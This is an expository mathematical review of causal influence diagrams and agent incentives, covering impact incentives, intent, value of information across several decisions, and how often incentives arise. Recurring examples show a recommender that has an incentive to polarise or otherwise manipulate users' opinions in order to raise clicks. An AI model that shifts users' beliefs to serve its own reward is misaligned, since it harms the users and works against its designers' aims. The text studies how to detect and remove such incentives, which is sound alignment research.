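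Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose a change of opinion makes half of the users more likely to click and the other half less likely by the same amount, and the system cannot tell the two halves apart. Expected clicks are then the same with or without the change, so the incentive is absent, even though the posts affect clicks through every user's opinions.

### Side effects and impact incentives

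An agent can change a variable predictably without gaining anything from the change. Suppose the recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a correct predictor forecasts, and moderate users click on polarising posts with probability 0.55 and neutral posts with probability 0.5. The recommender shows the polarising post because it is more likely to be clicked, and the user becomes polarised. The change in opinion does not affect the reward, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

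Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the redesigned recommender as one case of a more general method. They call a part of the environment delicate if an agent should not use it as a means to an end, and they train the agent to maximise only the effect of its actions that does not pass through it. This removes the incentive to control the delicate part, but they consider the method safe only if that part is also stable against side effects the agent has no motive to cause. The opinions in the example above are not stable.

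Carey's thesis adds a fifth concept, the **impact incentive**, that includes side effects. It compares the value of $X$ under a policy $\pi$ with its value under a baseline policy $\pi'$, given the same noise. For a distance function $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$, there is an impact incentive on $X$ relative to $\pi'$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})] > c.$$

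With the neutral post as the baseline, the recommender in the last example has an impact incentive on opinions, because its only optimal policy polarises the user. (The definition as printed in the thesis applies only to variables that are not descendants of the decision. This must be a slip, since no policy can affect those variables.)

A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if and only if $X$ and at least one utility are descendants of the decision. If $X$ is not a descendant, it has the same value under every policy. If no utility is a descendant, every policy is optimal, so the baseline is too, and its distance from itself is zero. If both are descendants, an incentive arises when the decision is 0 or 1 and the variables on the paths to $X$ and to the utility, including $X$ and the utility themselves, take the same value as the decision. The optimal policy then makes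 $X$ equal to 1, while a baseline that always sets the decision to 0 makes $X$ equal to 0.

The test rules out very little. If the decision can affect any utility, the test returns "possible" for every variable downstream of the decision. To learn more, an analyst has to specify the baseline and the functions.

Carey describes the impact incentive as more inclusive than the instrumental control incentive. This is true of the graphical criteria, because a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility makes both $X$ and the utility descendants of the decision. For individual models, it depends on whether the alternative decision $d$ may vary with the policy. The transmitter has no impact incentive on the receiver, because every policy is optimal and one of them always matches the baseline, but it does have an instrumental control incentive if $d$ may vary. If a single $d$ has to work for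 all optimal policies, Carey's claim holds, because every optimal policy then has an impact on $X$ relative to a baseline that always chooses $d$.

Designers who want to limit side effects can subtract an impact measure, a penalty that grows with the distance between $X$ and its baseline value. This adds an arrow from $X$ to a utility, so it makes an instrumental control incentive on $X$ possible where there may have been none. If the first version of the recommender loses 0.5 whenever the user becomes polarised, the polarising post earns 0.4 and the neutral post 0.5, so the system shows the neutral post. If the user had the opinion that a polarising post would have produced, the neutral post would earn only $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The system now has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, which leads it to keep the user moderate.

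Carey recommends removing the path if the worry is deliberate manipulation. Users can then still discover new interests, and their opinions may drift. An impact measure is more suitable if the designers want to keep a variable near a known good value, whatever causes it to change. For example, a recommender with an impact penalty would have an incentive to suppress extremist content from politically motivated creators.

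### Intent

Even a large, beneficial effect through $X$ may not be why an agent chose its policy. Suppose that moderate users click on the polarising post with probability 0.8 instead of 0.4. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because polarisation raises the click rate from 0.8 to 0.9. But it would choose the polarising post over the neutral one, which has a click rate of 0.5, even if the post had no effect on opinions.

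Everitt and colleagues recognised in 2021 that an account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) is finer in this respect, because it includes only the variables that determine which policy is optimal. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave a formal definition in 2018, which Carey calls additive intent and supplements with a reverse version, subtractive intent. Both compare the chosen policy $\pi^*$ with a worse policy $\pi'$:

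- **Additive intent:** $\pi'$ would do at least as well as $\pi^*$ does if $X$ took the value it has under $\pi^*$.
- **Subtractive intent:** $\pi^*$ would do no better than $\pi'$ does if $X$ took the value it has under $\pi'$.

The full definitions apply the condition to sets of variables. When a set meets the condition but would no longer meet it if any member were left out, every member counts as intended.

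The five models below have different click chances. In each, the optimal policy is to show the polarising post, which always changes the user's opinion. The entries for intent concern only the opinion and take the neutral post as $\pi'$.

| Neutral post: moderate / polarised user | Polarising post: moderate / polarised user | Instrumental control incentive | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
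|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | No | No | No |

The second row is the original example. According to additive intent, the system does not intend to polarise the user, because the polarising post would still beat the neutral one by 0.9 to 0.6 if the user were going to become polarised anyway. According to subtractive intent it does, because the polarising post would score only 0.4 without the change in opinion. Subtractive intent seems closer to what the designers were worried about. The post and the opinion raise the click rate together, and additive intent takes the opinion as given, so it doesn't capture how much the plan depends on it.

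Carey proves that both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The copying model is a witness for all three. The graph can therefore rule out intent, but it cannot distinguish between the first four rows of the table.

Intent also differs from an instrumental control incentive in that it depends on what the agent believes about the environment rather than how the environment really works. A recommender that wrongly believes its posts polarise users can still intend to polarise them. A missing path therefore rules out intent only if it is missing from a diagram of the environment as the agent believes it to be.

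## 2020–2025: what changes when the agent decides more than once

In 2020, Carey and colleagues restricted their incentive definitions to models with one decision. Most agents make many decisions, and the best choice at one can depend on how the agent chooses at the others. Two decisions are enough to show the difficulty. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies the diagram with the arrows $X \to D^1 \to D^2 \to U$ and $X \to U$. The agent observes a fair bit $X$ when choosing $D^1$, but observes only $D^1$ when choosing $D^2$. The utility $U$ is 1 if $D^2 = X$ and 0 otherwise.

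If the agent copies what it observes at both decisions, its utility is always 1. If it cannot observe $X$ at $D^1$, nothing it observes at $D^2$ depends on $X$, and no policy achieves more than 1/2. Observing $X$ at $D^1$ is therefore worth 1/2, because the agent can pass the bit on to $D^2$. But if an analyst holds $D^2$ constant at 0 to apply the theorems to a single decision, $D^1$ has no effect on the utility, and observing $X$ appears to have no value.

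An algorithm that improves one decision at a time can make the same mistake. While $D^2$ does not depend on $D^1$, the agent gains nothing by using $D^1$ to report $X$, and while $D^1$ does not depend on $X$, the agent gains nothing by making $D^2$ depend on $D^1$. The agent can therefore stay at 1/2 although 1 is attainable.

### Which half of the test carries over

The requisite-observation test remains sound when the agent makes several decisions. If we start with an optimal policy and fix its rules at every decision except $D$, the other decisions become ordinary variables with their own functions, which leaves a model with one decision. By Lemma 25, this model has an optimal rule for $D$ that ignores the nonrequisite observations, and the agent can use that rule without lowering its expected utility.

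Completeness can fail when the agent makes more than one decision. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin $C$ before making each of two decisions, $D^1$ and $D^2$. The coin affects only these decisions, and both decisions affect the utility $U$. The coin is requisite for $D^1$, because the path $C \to D^2 \to U$ is open given $D^1$. But the coin has no value in any compatible model, by an argument of Lee and Bareinboim. The agent's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after heads and after tails. At least one of these is as high as the average, so the agent can do at least as well without the coin by always acting as if it had shown that side. For example, if the aim is to make the two decisions match, the agent can choose 1 both times.

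If we fixed $D^2$'s rule as "copy the coin", the coin would be worth 1/2 to $D^1$ in this matching game. Fixing the other decisions can therefore overstate an observation's value as well as make it look worthless.

### Soluble diagrams

The theory is simplest when the agent can find its best rule at each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. To state this as a property of the graph, van Merwijk and colleagues follow Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) and add an extra parent $\Pi^i$ to each decision $D^i$, which stands for the agent's rule there. A diagram is **soluble** if its decisions have an order $D^1, \dots, D^n$ such that, for every $i$, the decision $D^i$ and its observations d-separate the earlier rules $\Pi^1, \dots, \Pi^{i-1}$ from the utilities downstream of $D^i$:

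$$\{\Pi^1, \dots, \Pi^{i-1}\} \perp \mathbf{U}^{D^i} \mid \{D^i\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}^{D^i}.$$

Roughly, a diagram is soluble when the agent remembers whatever still matters. Remembering all its past decisions and observations is always enough, but an agent can sometimes do with less. For example, a robot may see its current position but have no record of how it got there. The diagram is still soluble if the robot's future positions and rewards depend only on where it is now and how it moves from there.

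The signalling diagram is insoluble. If we put $D^1$ first, the path $\Pi^1 \to D^1 \leftarrow X \to U$ is open given $D^1$ and $D^2$. Intuitively, a report of "1" means one thing if $D^1$ copies the bit and the opposite if $D^1$ inverts it. Putting $D^2$ first also fails, because the best report depends on how the agent will interpret it at $D^2$.

### The criterion for soluble diagrams

With several decisions, removing one nonrequisite arrow can make another arrow nonrequisite. The reduction removes these arrows one at a time until no nonrequisite arrows remain, and the order of removal does not affect the result. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that a soluble diagram in which $D$ observes an environment variable $X$ admits positive value of information for $X$ at $D$ if and only if the arrow $X \to D$ survives this reduction. If $D$ does not observe $X$, we first add the arrow, provided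 the diagram stays soluble.

To see the chain of removals, suppose $D^2$ in the signalling diagram also observes $X$, which makes the diagram soluble. The arrow $X \to D^1$ is requisite at first, because $D^1$ can affect the utility through $D^2$ and $X$ affects it directly. But the arrow $D^1 \to D^2$ is nonrequisite, because $D^2$ already observes $X$. Once we remove it, $D^1$ no longer affects any utility, so $X \to D^1$ becomes nonrequisite too. In the original diagram, observing the bit at $D^1$ was worth 1/2 only because $D^2$ could not observe it.

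The theorem does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. In a diagram with the arrows $D^1 \to D^2$, $D^1 \to U$ and $D^2 \to U$, the arrow $D^1 \to D^2$ survives the reduction because $D^1$ affects the utility directly. But the agent can choose the best value for $D^1$ in advance, so it does not need to look up that decision when it makes the second one.

As an application, van Merwijk and colleagues consider an AI system that receives an order from a human at every step and sees nothing else. The arrows from the orders remain, so the orders can have positive value of information. This agrees with an earlier claim by Milli and colleagues that such a system can learn about its reward from the orders.

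### Building a witness from several systems

The single-decision construction is not enough to prove the "if" half of the theorem, because it relies on later variables copying their inputs, and a later decision need not copy its input.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram in which $D^1$ observes a fair bit $X$ and affects a variable $V$. The decision $D^2$ observes $X$, $V$ and a variable $W$, which depends on $V$ and on a hidden variable $Q$. The utility depends on $D^2$, $X$ and $Q$. The old construction sets the utility to 1 when $D^2 = X$, and we expect $D^1$ to send $X$ to $D^2$ through $V$. But $D^2$ observes $X$ directly, so $D^1$ does not need $X$.

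The solution is to give $D^2$ a reason to pass on what it gets from $D^1$:

- $V$ copies $D^1$.
- $Q$ consists of two independent fair bits, in positions 0 and 1.
- $W$ shows the bit of $Q$ in position $V$.
- $D^2$ names a position and a bit.
- The agent earns 1 if the named position equals $X$, and another 1 if $Q$ has the named bit in that position.

If the agent observes $X$ at $D^1$, it can set $V = X$. Then $W$ is the bit of $Q$ in position $X$, and the agent gets a utility of 2 by naming $V$ and $W$ at $D^2$. If it cannot observe $X$ at $D^1$, $V$ is the wrong position half the time. In those cases, its best choice at $D^2$ is to name position $X$ and guess the bit, which yields 1.5 on average. The maximum expected utility without this observation is therefore 1.75, so observing $X$ at $D^1$ is worth 0.25.

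For an arrow $X \to D$, the single-decision construction uses a control path from $D$ to a utility, an information path from $X$ to the same utility, and a path to $D$ from each collider on the information path. Van Merwijk and colleagues call these paths a **system**. If one of the paths enters another decision, the arrow it enters through needs its own system. In the example, the control path from $D^1$ enters $D^2$ through $V$, and the system for $V \to D^2$ uses the information path $V \to W \leftarrow Q \to U$. The systems form a tree rooted at the arrow under test. They always exist because every arrow into a decision in the reduced diagram is requisite.

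In a large diagram, the systems can share variables, which may let one part of the construction leak information to another. Van Merwijk and colleagues deal with this by splitting each shared variable into copies, building the witness on the larger diagram, and then merging the copies again. The merged variable holds the values of all its copies as a tuple, except that a merged utility is the sum of its copies, as in the example.

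For this to work, the map from the new diagram to the old one has to be a **homomorphism**, which means that it meets four conditions:

1. It sends decisions to decisions, utilities to utilities, and environment variables to environment variables.
2. It sends every arrow either to an arrow of the old diagram or to a single node.
3. If the old diagram has an arrow from a variable into a decision, the new one has arrows from all copies of the variable into all copies of the decision.
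4. If two decisions merge into one, the new diagram has an arrow between them.

The last two conditions ensure that the agent has the same information before and after the merger, so policies on the two diagrams correspond one to one and positive value of information carries over. Otherwise, the agent might observe something at a merged decision that was unavailable at one of its copies, and an observation that was valuable in the new diagram could be worthless in the old one.

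The proof builds a tree of systems, copies the shared variables and deletes the arrows that the tree does not use, except those into decisions. It then works backwards from the last decision, which can achieve its full utility only by passing on what it receives. Given that, the decision before it must do the same, and so on back to $D$, which must report $X$ and can do so only if it observes $X$.

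### A sufficient condition for the general case

Lee and Bareinboim give a condition under which the agent can drop observations without loss, even if the diagram is not soluble. Some optimal policy never randomises, and under such a policy anyone who knows all the observations of a decision also knows the decision. We may therefore add that decision to the conditioning set before checking d-separation. In the diagram with $D^1 \to D^2$, $D^1 \to U$ and $D^2 \to U$, this shows that the agent can choose $D^2$ without observing $D^1$, because $D^1$ observes nothing and so its value is known in advance.

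Their theorem generalises the argument about the coin. In one of their examples, $D^1$ sees a variable $A$, while $D^2$ sees a variable $B$ and a message $M$. The message can depend on $A$, $B$ and $D^1$, and the utility depends on $B$ and the two decisions. They remove observations as follows:

1. Expected utility is an average over the values of $A$, so the agent can behave as if $A$ always had its best value. $D^1$ then becomes a constant.
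2. For each value of $B$, expected utility is now an average over the messages. The agent can behave as if it had received the best message for that $B$.
3. $D^2$ therefore needs only $B$, and the agent can drop both $A$ and $M$.

In general, the theorem requires an ordering of the decisions in question, the observations to keep and the variables to drop, with three properties:

- *Rules.* Given these decisions and the kept observations, the utility is independent of the rules followed at these decisions.
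- *Kept observations.* Each kept observation is independent of the dropped variables and rules before it, given the earlier decisions and kept observations.
- *Order.* Each decision comes after everything it observes and before everything it affects.

The agent must also be able to fill in the dropped observations at each decision from the ones it keeps, by fixing variables at their best values as in the example. If all these conditions hold, the maximum expected utility stays the same. Lee and Bareinboim do not prove the converse.

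### What is known about insoluble diagrams

In 2024, Carey and colleagues tried to prove the converse and succeeded for the condition on rules. They showed that every observation in a diagram is material in some compatible model if every decision can affect the utility, every observation is requisite, and the condition on rules fails for every observation. The last requirement means that the rule at each decision remains d-connected to the utility when we condition on all decisions and observations except the one we are testing. (If that one is itself a decision, we also don't condition on what only it observes.)

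The signalling diagram meets these requirements, so both of its observations can be material. One of them is $D^2$'s observation of the earlier decision $D^1$, a case the criterion for soluble diagrams does not cover. The coin diagram does not meet the requirements, because conditioning on both decisions blocks every path from the rule at $D^1$ to the utility.

The proof needs a new kind of witness, because in an insoluble diagram one decision can do a computation meant for another. Suppose $D^1$ sees a fair bit $X$ and a variable $W$, while $D^2$ sees $X$ and $D^1$. In the single-decision construction, $W = X \oplus Q$ for a hidden fair bit $Q$, and $D^2$ has to match $Q$. But $D^1$ can compute $Q$ from $X$ and $W$ and send it to $D^2$, which then doesn't need $X$.

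Carey and colleagues prevent this by making the hidden information too large to send. $Q$ now has two bits, $W$ is the bit in position $X$, and $D^1$ can take only two values. $D^2$ earns 1 if it names a position in $Q$ and the bit there. If $D^2$ sees $X$, it always succeeds, because $D^1$ sends the bit and $X$ gives the position. Without $X$, $D^2$ has to get both from a one-bit message, and the best policy succeeds 3/4 of the time. Observing $X$ is therefore worth 1/4 at $D^2$.

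In the general construction, the agent must carry a random string of $k$ bits from the start of a path to the utility. Carey and colleagues choose $k$ so that $2^k > (k+c)bc$, where $b$ is the largest number of observations at any decision and $c$ is the largest number of the construction's paths that pass through any one variable. With $k$ this large, the decision's other observations cannot carry enough information to replace the missing one.

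The paper leaves open whether the remaining conditions are necessary. When they fail, it can still find paths like those of a system, but it has no general method for turning those paths into a witness. In one diagram, it constructs a witness by adding noise. $D^1$ sees $X$ and the two bits of $Q$, and sends one bit to $D^2$. $D^2$ sees $X$, $D^1$ and a copy $C$ of $X$ that is right 99% of the time. The agent earns 10 if $D^2$ names a position and the right bit of $Q$, and another 1 if the named position equals $C$. With $X$ it can get 10.99. Without $X$ it does best to trust $C$, which yields 10.95, so $X$ is material. If $C$ were exact, $D^2$ would not need to see $X$, because it could read $X$ from $C$.

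The noise stops working if two further decisions lie between $C$ and the utility. Under the intended policy, these decisions pass on $C$. But the agent also observes $X$ at both and can use them to pass on $X$ instead. It can then recover $X$ from them at $D^2$ and earn the full 11 without observing $X$ there. This failure is in one model and does not prove that $X$ is worthless in every model that fits the diagram. Carey and colleagues call the difficulty superimposition and think a complete criterion will need new ideas.

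More recently, Benthall and Lujan (2026) extended the models themselves in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. Their models describe a single agent that decides repeatedly, and include how its memory forms, whereas the arrows in the diagrams above fix in advance what the agent can remember. The contributions they list concern how to combine and solve such models and do not include an incentive test.

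### Treating the whole policy as one decision

An analyst can avoid the problem of several decisions by drawing a single decision $\Pi$, the choice of a complete policy. The original decisions become ordinary variables that depend on $\Pi$ and on the same observations as before. The agent can still coordinate its decisions because it chooses all their rules together. In the signalling diagram, it finds the policy for $D^1$ and $D^2$ that earns 1.

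The agent chooses its policy before it observes anything, so no arrow leads into $\Pi$. The path criterion therefore rules out a response incentive on every variable, including $X$, although the agent can earn 1 only with a policy that makes $D^1$ respond to $X$. The value of information now measures what the agent would gain by seeing $X$ before it chooses a policy, which is zero in the signalling game because the best policy already earns 1. The single node therefore does not show which decision uses which information. The test for instrumental control can still help, but it counts the agent's own later actions as variables the agent controls.

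### Fixing the rules at the other decisions

The alternative is to look at one decision at a time with the rules at all the others held fixed, earlier as well as later ones. The results then depend on which rules we fix, as the signalling game and the coin show. The extended version of the 2021 paper in Carey's thesis makes this dependence part of the definition. Take any statement about a single-decision model, such as "there is a response incentive on $X$". To evaluate it at the decision $D^i$, we choose a policy, substitute its rules for all the other decisions, and check whether the statement holds in the resulting model. Carey distinguishes four versions, according to whether the statement must hold

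- for all optimal policies (*A-optimal*),
- for at least one optimal policy (*E-optimal*),
- for all policies (*A-pre-optimal*), or
- for at least one policy (*E-pre-optimal*).

The optimal versions describe a fully trained agent, while the pre-optimal ones also cover an agent whose other decisions may still be bad.

Carey's example is a combination lock that opens, for a utility of 1, if the agent enters 9 twice. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because it gets the reward only if that digit is also 9. If it enters 8 first, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so it has no such incentive. There is therefore an A-optimal incentive but no A-pre-optimal one. The same is true of an impact incentive, which requires every optimal policy to move a variable away from its baseline value. If the baseline for the second digit is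 0, the impact incentive is present after a 9 but absent after an 8, because entering 0 is then as good as entering any other digit.

The same definitions apply to the signalling game and to the game in which two decisions that see a coin have to match:

| Incentive | All optimal policies | Some optimal policy | All policies | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: instrumental control of the second digit, at the second decision | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
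| Signalling: response to $X$, at $D^1$ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coin: response to the coin, at $D^1$ | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the coin game, one optimal policy copies the coin at both decisions. If we fix $D^2$ to this rule, the agent has to respond to the coin at $D^1$. Another optimal policy always chooses 1, and if we fix $D^2$ to that, the agent can ignore the coin at $D^1$. An agent may therefore have a response incentive at one decision only because of a rule it follows at another, which it could give up without losing expected utility.

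The single-decision tests for response, instrumental control and impact answer the question in the last column. We draw the other decisions as ordinary variables and test $D^i$. If the incentive is impossible, it is absent whatever rules the agent follows at the other decisions, so none of the four versions can occur. If it is possible, the single-decision witness assigns functions to the other decisions. An agent could follow these functions as rules, so some model has an E-pre-optimal incentive. But the rules may be part of only some optimal policies, or of none. In the coin diagram, a response incentive at $D^1$ is possible under the test, yet no compatible model has an A-optimal one, because every such model has an optimal policy that ignores the coin at both decisions. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues left it to future work to apply their methods to the value of control, response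 incentives and instrumental control incentives.

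## What a possible incentive is, and how often it is an actual one

When a graphical test returns "possible", at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model, choosing all its utilities, probabilities and functions to suit the variable they are testing. The result therefore doesn't establish whether a particular system with that diagram has the incentive, or how strong the incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. For example, dividing all the utilities in a model by a million also divides the value of information by a million, but if the original model has the incentive, so does the new one.

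A possible incentive is easily mistaken for an actual one. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software library for influence diagrams, avoids this in its grade predictor example. It correctly says that "there exists a parameterisation" in which the system would benefit from knowing the high school, the education or the grade. Everitt and colleagues are less careful about the recommender, as they were about race in the grade example. They write that the user's influenced opinions have an instrumental control incentive, rather than that they may have one.

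### One variable at a time

Each theorem provides a model in which one variable has one incentive, but that model may lack the other possible incentives. For example, only seeing the coin has value in the matching game, and only setting it has value in the luck game.

A single payoff rule can combine the two. Suppose the player earns 1 for a correct call and another 1 if the coin falls heads. She averages 1 if she can't see the coin, 1.5 if she can, and 2 if she can also set it. Seeing the coin is now worth 1/2, and being able to set it as well is worth another 1/2.

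This works for any single-decision diagram, as long as we let the variables take enough values:

1. Take one witness model for each possible incentive.
2. Let every variable, including the decision, hold a tuple with one entry per witness model, and add up the utilities.
3. The entries are independent of one another, so the agent solves the witness models separately, and its best attainable expected utility is the sum of theirs.

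If the agent loses an observation in the combined model, it loses at least what that observation was worth in the observation's own witness model. The same argument applies to the value of control. The other two incentives also remain, because an optimal policy for the combined model must be optimal in every part of it. Some model therefore has all the possible incentives at once. But we chose this model, so we still don't know how common such models are.

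### Dependence is almost universal

The corresponding question for d-separation has a much stronger answer. A Bayesian network is a graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents. Its distribution is faithful if it has no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. Meek (2013) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, a 1995 conference paper, that almost all discrete distributions for a given graph are faithful. If we draw the table entries from any smooth distribution, the resulting joint distribution is faithful with probability one.

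The simplest graph, $X \to U$ with two binary variables, shows why. Let $a$ be the chance that $U=1$ when $X=0$, and $b$ the chance when $X=1$. The variables are independent only if $a=b$. In the square of all pairs $(a,b)$, this is a diagonal line, which has no area. In general, an independence that d-separation does not imply requires the table entries to satisfy a polynomial equation. Some choice of entries violates this equation, so its solutions have measure zero. A graph has finitely many such equations, so their solutions together also have measure zero.

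Meek also distinguished atomic completeness, where each dependence that the graph allows holds in some distribution, from strong completeness, where a single distribution has all of them. The theorems about incentives establish atomic completeness, and combining witness models as above establishes strong completeness.

More recently, *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extended the result beyond particular families of distributions. It proved that the faithful distributions for a graph form an open and dense set, with the distance between two distributions measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. "Open" means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and "dense" means that every distribution for the graph has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it.

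They also describe exceptions, in which a variable is constant or an exact copy of another, or the effects along two paths cancel. For example, opening a window may make a thermostat turn up the heating just enough to keep the room at the same temperature.

### How often an observation is worth having

Only some possible incentives are also typical. Everitt and colleagues give no frequencies, so the calculations below are our own. They cover the smallest diagrams, with binary variables.

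Take the diagram $X \to D$, $X \to U$, $D \to U$. Let $X$ take both values with positive probability, and draw the four utilities $U(d,x)$ independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Write

$$\Delta_x = U(1,x) - U(0,x)$$

for the advantage of decision 1 over decision 0 when $X = x$. The observation is material exactly when $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ have opposite signs, because otherwise one decision is best for both values of $X$. Each advantage is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so $X$ is **material in half of all draws**. The utility itself depends on $X$ in almost every draw.

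The two results differ because independence requires an exact equality, which a small change in the parameters can break. But an observation is worthless whenever one decision is best in every situation, and if that decision is best by a clear margin, the observation stays worthless after a small change.

This holds for all single-decision diagrams in which the value of information can be positive. The best attainable expected utility changes continuously with the parameters, so every model close enough to a witness is also a witness. We can also build a model in which the utility nearly copies the decision whatever else happens. Choosing 1 is then best by a clear margin in every context, in this model and in all models close to it, so no observation is material. So if we draw the parameters from a distribution that covers the whole parameter space, and the variables have enough values for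 the witness, the share of models with positive value of information is strictly between 0 and 1.

We can also calculate how much an observation is worth. If $X$ is a fair bit and the advantages have opposite signs, the value of information is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min(|\Delta_0|, |\Delta_1|),$$

because an agent that cannot see $X$ chooses wrongly half the time and will choose so that its mistakes are the cheaper ones. Each $|\Delta_x|$ exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^2$. The chance that the value of information exceeds $v$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2v)^4$ for $0 \le v \le 1/2$. It averages 0.05 over all draws, and only about one draw in five has a value above 0.1.

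### How often the other incentives are present

For instrumental control, consider the diagram $D \to X \to U$. Let $q_d$ be the chance that $X=1$ under decision $d$, and let $u_x$ be the utility when $X=x$. If the optimal decision is $d^*$ and the alternative is $d$, the effect through $X$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}] = (q_d - q_{d^*})(u_1 - u_0).$$

This is zero only if the two chances are equal or the two utilities are equal. If we draw all four numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, either equality has probability zero, so the incentive is present with probability 1.

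Meek's argument extends this to larger diagrams. We can generate a random model by drawing the utilities, and the probabilities of all the functions that could determine each variable from its parents, from a smooth distribution. For a given context, optimal decision and alternative, the effect through $X$ is zero only if these parameters satisfy a polynomial equation. The equation fails in the model where every variable on the path copies the one before it, so its solutions have measure zero. Almost every model therefore has all the instrumental control incentives that its diagram admits.

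But the effect can still be tiny. In the three-node example, it is below 0.01 in about 15% of draws. Meek makes a similar point about learning graphs from data, suggesting that the interesting problem is near-violations of faithfulness rather than exact ones.

Depending on the diagram, control over a variable $X$ can have positive value in almost every draw or in only some. In the diagram $X \to D$, $X \to U$, $D \to U$, control has positive value unless the agent can do equally well under both values of $X$, so it has positive value in almost every draw. But a sensor $X$ that reports a hidden bit $Y$ can help only by improving the agent's information. If the sensor is imperfect and the utility depends on $Y$ and $D$, control over the sensor has positive value only when the best decision depends on $Y$, which happens in half of all draws when the utilities are drawn as before.

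Observing that sensor is worthwhile even less often, because its reading helps only if it is reliable enough to change the decision. If $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the sensor is right 75% of the time, the reading is material in 30% of draws. At 90% accuracy, it is material in 43%.

The table below compares three of the incentives. In the first two rows, $X$ is a fair bit. The averages include draws where the incentive is absent, and the size for instrumental control is the absolute value of the effect through $X$.

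| Incentive on $X$ | Diagram | Share of draws with the incentive | Average size | Share with size above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | $X \to D$, $X \to U$, $D \to U$ | 1/2 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Value of control | $X \to D$, $X \to U$, $D \to U$ | Almost all | 0.13 | 55% |
| Instrumental control incentive | $D \to X \to U$ | Almost all | 0.11 | 38% |

In the first diagram, a response incentive on $X$ is present in half of all draws, because it is equivalent to materiality there. The share is also 1/2 if $X$ affects the decision only through an observation $W$ that takes the place $X$ had in the first diagram, however weakly $X$ influences $W$. If the chance that $W=1$ differs at all between the two values of $X$, changing $X$ must change $W$ under some noise value, and the definition requires no more than this. In the grade example, there would be a response incentive on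 race even if race changed the school of only one applicant in a million.

### How far the shares depend on the way we draw parameters

The figure of 1/2 for the value of information doesn't require uniform utilities. Any continuous distribution gives the same result if the four draws are independent and identically distributed. But utilities in real problems are rarely independent, because an action that works well in one situation tends to work well in similar ones. Suppose the advantages $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$ follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $\rho$. They have opposite signs with probability

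$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 1/2 for $\rho = 0$, 1/3 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 14% for $\rho = 0.9$.

Additional observations have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent sees $n$ bits, all of which affect the utility directly, and we draw the utility of each decision independently for every combination of the bits. A given bit is then immaterial only if the best decision stays the same whenever that bit changes and the others don't. There are $2^{n-1}$ combinations of the other bits, so the bit is material with probability

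$$1 - 2^{-2^{n-1}}.$$

This share is 3/4 for two bits and 255/256 for four. With two bits, both are material in 5/8 of draws, exactly one in 1/4 and neither in 1/8. A large share under independent draws may therefore reflect only the assumption that every combination of observations is a completely new situation.

The phrase "almost all" also depends on how we draw the parameters. Suppose there is no noise after the decision and every variable and utility is 0 or 1, with all functions equally likely. In $D \to X \to U$, half of the functions for $X$ ignore the decision and half of the functions for $U$ ignore $X$, so the instrumental control incentive is present in only 1/4 of models. In the diagram with an observation, $X$ is material under 2 of the 16 possible utility functions, or 1/8: one rewards a decision that matches $X$, and the other rewards a decision that differs from it.

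A further problem is that designers don't choose a system's parameters at random. Random draws would almost never make effects cancel exactly, but a designer may aim for this. The thermostat cancels the effect of the open window because someone built it to keep the temperature constant, and utility indifference also relies on exact compensation.

### What the diagram cannot express

A complete test finds every negative result that follows from the diagram it is given. An analyst who knows more about the system can sometimes draw a finer diagram and get further negative results. Suppose a delivery robot earns 3 for taking the short route and 1 for the long one, and another 2 if the customer has already decided to leave a tip. The robot sees the customer's decision $X$ before it chooses the route $D$. There are two ways to draw the utility:

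- **One node.** The total payoff $U$ has arrows from $D$ and $X$. Nothing blocks the direct path $X \to U$, so $X$ is requisite and its value of information is possible.
- **Two nodes.** The payment for the route, $U^1$, has an arrow from $D$, and the tip, $U^2$, has an arrow from $X$. Only $U^1$ is downstream of the decision, and conditioning on $D$ blocks the path $X \to D \to U^1$. So $X$ is nonrequisite, and both its value of information and a response incentive on it are impossible.

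The robot's total utility is the same in both cases, and it should always take the short route. The first result is still correct, because the one-node diagram also fits systems in which the tip depends on the route. The two-node diagram excludes these systems. Since the robot's model is compatible with both diagrams, the negative result from the second one applies to it.

Splitting other variables can help in the same way. Suppose a recommender's posts change only a user's political opinions, while clicks depend only on the user's opinions about sport. If the diagram has a single node for opinions, that node lies on a path from posts to clicks, so an instrumental control incentive is possible. With a separate node for each kind of opinion, neither lies on such a path, so the incentive is impossible for both.

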